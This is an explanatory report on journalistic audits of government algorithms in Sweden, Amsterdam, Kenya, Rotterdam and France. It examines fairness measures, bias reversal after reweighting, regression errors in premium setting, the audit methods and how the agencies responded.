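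The evidence of unequal treatment is strongest for women. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often, and its flags on them were less likely to be right. For people with a foreign background, the measures conflict. The model selected them far more often than people with a Swedish background, but its flags on them were 1.20 times as likely to be right, so by precision it was people with a Swedish background who were at a disadvantage.

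Lighthouse also applied an "equal burden" test, proposed by Petersen and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark. A model passes if each group's share of the people flagged equals its share of the people who make mistakes. For the model to pass, people with a foreign background would have to make mistakes nearly 2.5 times as often as others. The model failed for all four characteristics. However, the test is hard to pass when an agency checks only about 1 applicant in 190, because a group whose average risk is slightly higher can make up a much larger share of the riskiest cases. A model could therefore fail even if its scores were accurate.

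The team used a bootstrap to check that the differences were not due to chance. It drew 10,000 new samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and counted how often a difference changed direction. This is a sensible precaution when the results depend on only 1,047 people. However, a bootstrap cannot correct a wrong assumption, such as that the model scored every applicant.

The agency's own fairness procedure gave a different result. It first compares a group's share of the people the model selects with its share of a random sample. The group fails if its share has doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 percentage points. The agency runs a second check only if a group fails the first. The group fails the second if its share of correct flags differs from its share of all flags by more than 10 percentage points. If a group fails both, the legal department decides whether the agency can use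 the model anyway. When Lighthouse ran the 2017 data through the procedure, only people with higher education failed the first check, because their share had halved. Every group passed the second.

These limits are very wide. Men's share could fall from 44 percent to just above 22 percent without the model failing. The model would then select about 3.5 women for every man (Lighthouse says nearly four), and a woman's chance of selection would be 2.8 times a man's. The check on correct flags is also weak for small groups. If a group accounts for 9 percent of all flags and every one is wrong, its share of correct flags is zero. The difference is only 9 points, so the model passes.

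### Reweighting and reversal in Amsterdam

Smart Check's 15 variables did not include gender or nationality, so a copying test on those traits would have found nothing. Lighthouse instead used the city's counts of correct and incorrect flags.

In the pre-pilot, the original model wrongly flagged non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western nationals, according to Lighthouse Reports. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women, according to the story published by the Pulitzer Center. The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do before they adopt a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

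The city tried to fix the model by reweighting its training data. It gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality, and less to the others, among cases marked worth investigating. It did the reverse among the remaining cases. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and the "worth investigating" label, which reduced the influence of variables that act as proxies for nationality. On the pre-pilot applications, the retrained model had almost the same false positive share for both groups. But the gaps grew in the false discovery rate and between full-time parents and other applicants. The figures for the reweighted model are the ones that did not fully match the city's bias report.

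From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people for investigation, and its flags were hardly more accurate than the caseworkers'. Lighthouse thinks the cutoff for flagging was too low and could have been raised, but it could not explain why the bias had reversed. Reweighting alone does not explain it, since the same model had looked balanced on the pre-pilot applications.

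Chance may have contributed to the 22 percent difference. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men, chance would be a much less likely explanation. Lighthouse's Amsterdam note has no significance test like the Swedish bootstrap.

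The gap in the false discovery rate widened after reweighting. Lighthouse overstates what Chouldechova's relation implies when it says that mathematics guaranteed a trade-off like this. Several gaps can narrow together even without a more accurate model.

If the city had discarded a random 41 percent of the original model's flags on non-Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would have fallen from 44 to 26 percent, the same as for Dutch applicants. The false discovery rates would not have changed, because a random draw removes correct and incorrect flags in equal proportion. The gap in the share flagged would have shrunk from 18.5 percentage points to 3.3, and the gap in the false positive share would have narrowed slightly. The city would also have missed about 1,450 more cases per 10,000 non-Dutch applicants. A city might find that unacceptable, or object to a lottery applied only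 to non-Dutch applicants, but the change is mathematically possible.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) also showed, with calculations and five real datasets, that many models can treat groups equally on several measures at once, within a small margin, even when the groups differ moderately. With Amsterdam's proportions, a model that flagged about a quarter of each group could have a precision of 70 percent for non-Dutch and 65 percent for Dutch applicants, with false positive rates of 19 and 17 percent. It would miss 70 and 65 percent, respectively, of the cases worth investigating. The city's 15 variables may not have contained enough information to build such a model.

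### The rebuilt model in Kenya

Kenya's model uses household consumption, the value of what a household uses, as a stand-in for income, and households pay 2.75 percent of the predicted amount. Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the urban and rural versions from the 2021 survey and measured, in money, how far their predictions were from the recorded consumption of households left out of training. The urban version explained 66 percent of the variation in consumption and the rural version 46 percent. The rebuilt model overestimated the consumption of 80 percent of the poorest households and underestimated that of more than 60 percent of the richest.

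This follows from how regression works. Households that give the same answers get the same prediction, which is close to the average for households like them. If two families have the same roof, toilet and radio but one eats much less, the prediction for the poorer one is too high. The less the variables explain, the closer the predictions are to the overall average. A rural household two standard deviations below average would typically get a prediction only about 0.9 standard deviations below (2 × 0.46), measured on the model's logarithmic scale. For an urban household equally far below average, the prediction would be about 1.3 below.

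One surveyed couple in Murang'a County sometimes skipped meals for lack of food. They had a covered toilet and a radio, and the husband had completed a year of vocational school. Under the model, they would owe more than 2.5 times what they should pay.

Any imperfect regression would overestimate most of the poorest households, so the 80 percent figure does not show that Kenya's officials built their model badly. But it is a reason against using such predictions to set premiums. IDinsight had warned before the launch that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and that the survey was out of date.

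The changes IDinsight recommended might not have helped. They included the two-step design and fixed rules, such as moving every household whose head was retired or not working into one income band. When Lighthouse tested the changes on the survey data, the share of households placed correctly fell from 54 to 47 percent. With or without the changes, the model placed nearly half of low-income households in too high a band.

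The rebuilt model may still differ from the deployed one, though it explains about as much of the variation as a model in a working paper that used the same survey. At least one author of that paper was involved in the early development of the official system. Even a test of an exact copy would differ from real use, because trained surveyors collected the test data, while people who register for insurance fill in an online form themselves. The authority says it takes some answers from government databases to avoid this problem.

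## Working with partners, checking the results and publishing the method

In Rotterdam, Lighthouse ran the tests itself and shared the rest of the work with four partners. The American magazine WIRED had the largest role. Lighthouse says the two newsrooms spent six months turning the findings into a four-part series about the model, the people it flagged, Denmark's benefits administration and the companies that sell such systems. WIRED also supplied editors and designers. Vers Beton, a local newspaper that knew the city, helped find people the model had flagged. Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative outlet, examined the developers' design choices with its own data team. The radio programme VPRO Argos covered the investigation itself and why journalists should look into algorithms.

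The team says in its Pulitzer Center guide that its investigation needed a small group of data reporters and reporters with ties to the community, and that such a project does not need experts in machine learning.

### How interviews and tests guided each other

Testing one variable at a time was fairly easy, but Rotterdam's model scored every combination of variables differently. If each of the 315 variables had only two possible values, there would be nearly 10^95 combinations. The reporters used what they learned in interviews to choose realistic combinations, which they called archetypes, and ran these through the model.

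The scores also helped the reporters decide whom to look for. Single mothers with a migration background had some of the highest scores, so three reporters from Lighthouse and Vers Beton spent weeks sitting in on mothers' informal support groups. They also visited community centres and welfare lawyers and searched Facebook groups. Many people were afraid to talk because they had already suffered penalties such as a temporary loss of benefits. Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two, agreed to talk. The city had investigated her repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong, and she described the toll on her health.

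An investigation could also start for reasons unrelated to the model. To find out what had happened in particular cases, the reporters asked recipients to request their own risk scores and variables under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Normally only the recipients themselves can request this data, so the reporters first had to win their trust. The records of one recipient, Oran, showed that his mental health problems had contributed to his score.

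Because test results guided the search, the people in the stories resemble the profiles the model scored highest. Their accounts show what an investigation can do to someone, but not how often that happens.

The team wished it had brought in local newsrooms earlier, as it did in Kenya, where Africa Uncensored sent the first request for records nine months before publication. The credits in The Elephant, a Kenyan outlet that ran the story, list Purity Mukami under both reporting and data analysis.

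The Kenyan interviews also produced evidence, though only from recollection, of what officials intended. Tests of the model could not have shown this, because any imperfect regression makes similar errors. David Khaoya, a health economist who helped develop the system as a consultant, told the reporters that the government could try to classify either poor or rich households correctly, and chose the rich. He said a rich household charged too little would never complain, while a poor household charged too much could appeal. An unnamed engineer recalled the government asking whether the model could have "a higher yield".

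### Checks before publication

Lighthouse had never examined such a complex model and thought the risk of error was high. Computer scientists, statisticians and human rights experts reviewed its method before and after the Rotterdam experiment. The early review was useful because the experts could object to a test before anyone knew whether the results would make a good story.

The team then added a footnote to every claim and number in the story and the methodology note, citing the result that supported it. Footnotes help catch copying mistakes and unsupported claims, but they cannot show that a source is right. For example, Lighthouse's page on Rotterdam repeats the verdict that the model hardly beat random selection, but the city's own evaluation contradicts this.

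Dhruv Mehrotra, a data reporter at WIRED, also red-teamed the method, attacking it as a hostile critic would. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025), a chapter on the Rotterdam model, lists him as an author of both the methodology note and the WIRED story, so his red teaming was an internal check, unlike the academics' review.

Finally, Lighthouse sent the city its method and results and gave it three weeks to reply. Reporters often allow only days or hours, which is too little time for an agency to rerun an analysis and find a mistake.

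Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the rebuilt Kenyan model, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). The Social Health Authority did not answer the reporters' detailed list of findings and questions, and nobody there confirmed that the rebuilt model matched the one in use.

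### What an outsider can reproduce

Along with the methodology note, the team published its Rotterdam materials and results on GitHub, in a public Lighthouse Reports repository named suspicion_machine that holds the data and scripts. The guide for journalists links to the source code, the list of variables, the city's evaluations and the model file, which anyone can open in RStudio, a statistics program. Synthetic records replace the personal data.

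Readers who do not write code can use *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a website that runs the city's model and lets visitors explore how it calculates a score. Its makers also turned it into a physical installation.

With these materials, an outsider can invent a person, change one trait and compare the two scores, or repeat the copying test on the synthetic records. The Versluis thesis shows that others can use the materials. But nobody can reproduce the figures from the real training data, which Lighthouse decided to delete after publication. On the synthetic records, the simple comparison of women and men gives the opposite result from the real data. Without outcome data, nobody can check how often the model's flags were wrong either.

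The other audits vary in how much outsiders can reproduce. In Kenya, anyone who obtains the survey can rebuild the model from the formula and the variables. In Amsterdam, outsiders can recalculate the fairness measures from the city's totals, but would need the city's help to check those totals.

### The agencies' answers

Rotterdam called the results "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable" and said other governments should know about the risks of using algorithms. The word "partly" doesn't specify which findings the city accepted, but the response differed sharply from the alderman's earlier claim that the model had no bias in its inputs or outputs.

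The Swedish agency told Computer Weekly in November 2024 that its system complied with the law and that applicants entitled to a benefit would receive it "regardless of whether their application was flagged". The main finding was about who had to undergo a check, which this reply does not address. Computer Weekly reports that a high enough score triggered an investigation automatically, so human judgement came in only after the applicant was already under investigation.

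In France, CNAF has made a related argument in the court case that La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations began in 2024. The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and CNAF says that its risk score is not such a decision. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a filing in the case, cites a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated the calculation of a credit score as a decision in itself. It also quotes minutes from CNAF's ethics committee, according to which staff see cases in descending order of score and check those in the top 1 percent almost without exception. If the minutes are accurate, human discretion makes little difference for the people with the highest scores.

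CNAF also concedes, in a passage La Quadrature du Net quotes, that its targeting falls "by construction" more on low-income households than on richer ones. It adds that selecting households at random, or by the size of their benefit, would put different pressure on certain groups. But random selection would give every household the same chance of a check, so the stronger argument against it is that it finds fewer errors.

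Kenya's authority responded only after publication, in a statement reported by Nairobi Leo. It said that under the old insurance fund, someone with an informal income of 10,000 shillings a month paid 500 shillings, or 5 percent, while someone on 1 million paid 0.17 percent. Everyone now owes 2.75 percent of household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings, so a household on 10,000 shillings should pay 300, or 3 percent.

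That household is better off only if the model predicts its income correctly. Grace, a volunteer who registers poor families in Nairobi, told the reporters that most of them have to pay 650 shillings a month. At a rate of 2.75 percent, that corresponds to a monthly income of about 23,600 shillings. A household that actually has an income of 10,000 shillings would pay 6.5 percent of it, more than under the old fund.

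The authority also said it groups households into income bands and charges the lowest rate in each. If so, real premiums may be lower than those the rebuilt model calculated, and Lighthouse may have overestimated the overcharging. But a low rate within a band is little help to a household the model has put in the wrong band. The authority advises anyone with an inaccurate premium to appeal. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay while pregnant, told Africa Uncensored that the automated appeal line had refused her without giving a reason.

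### Criticism of the method

Van Schie and colleagues object that audits like Lighthouse's are often difficult to carry out before an agency starts using a model, so they tend to come after people have been harmed. They propose studying the variables beforehand, in light of the history of the welfare system. To show how, they used a list that a Rotterdam alderman made public in August 2021. It gives each variable's importance to the model relative to age, which is set at 100. These are some of the entries:

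| Variable | Relative importance | Removed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.00 | No |
| Days since the city imposed a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | Yes |
| Psychological problems that hinder work | 7.33 | Yes |

The chapter links these variables to an old suspicion of migrant women who have children young and raise them outside a conventional family. That suspicion came partly from publicly funded Dutch research from the 1970s that associated Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and reliance on welfare. The chapter also notes that the list contains no data on how much a person received in benefits or whether they met the legal conditions.

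The table supports their approach in one respect, because anyone could have noticed without a model file that the city removed gender but kept the mother's age at first childbirth, an obvious proxy for it. But an importance of 9.90 does not show whether being a woman raises or lowers the score, so Lighthouse needed the model to find out. Importance figures also exist only after someone has trained a model, so an earlier review would have only the variable names to work from and could warn an agency of likely discrimination but not measure it.

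Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology makes a different criticism, of fairness methods in general, in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article on the university's news site Cursor, these methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether there is a good reason for it, which population to use for the comparison, or what the difference means for the people at a disadvantage.

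Lighthouse's interviews address the last of these problems, but the other two remain. In Rotterdam, the team could not tell whether there was a good reason for women's higher scores, and in Sweden, the result for people with a foreign background depended on which people the comparison included.

Even with complete data, no fairness measure could settle the legal question in the French case, which a court has to decide. La Quadrature du Net argues that a model discriminates directly if a legally protected trait raises a person's score, even if the scores are accurate. A trait raises the score whenever its coefficient is positive. CNAF replies that it needs the same information to calculate benefits. The plaintiffs answer that using a trait to calculate a payment puts nobody at a disadvantage, but using it to select people for checks does.

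Weerts also criticises trying to make a model fair by requiring equal results, because there are "a billion ways" to achieve them and many may not serve the original purpose. Amsterdam's experience is consistent with her criticism, since reweighting balanced the model's results on past applications but the balance did not last into the live pilot.

### What changed afterwards

Publication did not stop either the Rotterdam or the Amsterdam model. Rotterdam had put its model on hold by mid-2021, months before Lighthouse and VPRO published their first story about it. According to the abstract of van Schie and colleagues' chapter, the city discontinued the model in 2023, after Lighthouse's report, but in the chapter itself van Schie and colleagues date its use to 2018–2021. Amsterdam ended its pilot in 2023, two years before Lighthouse published that audit.

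The evidence that the investigations had an effect is strongest in Sweden. According to Computer Weekly, the investigation by Lighthouse and Svenska Dagbladet prompted the data protection authority to begin an inspection in June 2025. The welfare agency stopped using the model during the inspection. It said it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law. It also said it had no plans to bring the model back, because it now receives absence data from employers. The data protection authority closed the case in November 2025 because the model was no longer in use, without ruling on whether the model had been lawful.

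In France, campaigners had been seeking the code since 2022, and the court case is due in large part to their own work. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), ten more organisations have joined the case, bringing the total to 25. In October 2025, the French Ombudsperson sent the court an opinion that the group says confirmed serious discrimination.

The plaintiffs have since obtained an internal CNAF study covering all recipients in 2024. It found that people on several benefits, including the minimum income, were over-represented among the top 5 percent of scores in both the old model and its replacement. CNAF disputes that its own study is reliable or significant. The plaintiffs reply that the model led to checks on about 1.9 percent of households in 2021, so the top 5 percent should include almost everyone it selects. They think the imbalance is very unlikely to disappear within that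 smaller group, though the study did not test this.

CNAF began using the replacement in January 2026 and described it in a press dossier, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). The model is designed to identify cases likely to involve an overpayment of more than €600 over six months. It uses 17 variables for periods before CNAF introduced pre-filled income declarations and 11 for periods after. The dossier lists them all, and CNAF has published the source code and every coefficient online. CNAF excluded nationality, gender and place of residence, along with data on logins, contacts with the agency and earlier checks. It kept income, calling the recipient's economic situation unavoidable.

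CNAF says the new model resulted from changes in regulation and the move to pre-filled declarations, and that the risk of discrimination guided its design. Press coverage and the lawsuit may also have contributed, but the dossier doesn't list either as a reason.

The dossier also states that the model accounts for less than 1 percent of CNAF's checks. Those 31.5 million checks include automatic data comparisons. In 2024, the model accounted for 6.5 percent of the 2.5 million checks that staff carried out on documents or in person. That is about 160,000 checks, or roughly one for every 85 households.

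CNAF also weakened its own argument that publication would help recipients game the model when it published the coefficients of a model in use. The new model no longer contains variables that a recipient could change with an email. Recipients do control one remaining variable, the number of downward corrections to their pre-filled income. But someone who wants to understate that income has to make such a correction, and could avoid suspicion only by keeping the corrections small or rare. According to CNAF (2026), recipients approve 96 percent of the pre-filled declarations without asking for changes.

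The version in use when the plaintiffs went to court remained secret. La Quadrature du Net requested the code again in January 2026 and had received no answer when it filed its brief in February. The court had not ruled by then. The plaintiffs expected a hearing in the spring and wanted the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

Kenya's authority responded to the May 2026 investigation by promising clearer premium decisions, faster appeals and alternative ways to resolve disputes, according to Nairobi Leo. These measures could help households that contest a premium, but they would not change how the model calculates premiums.
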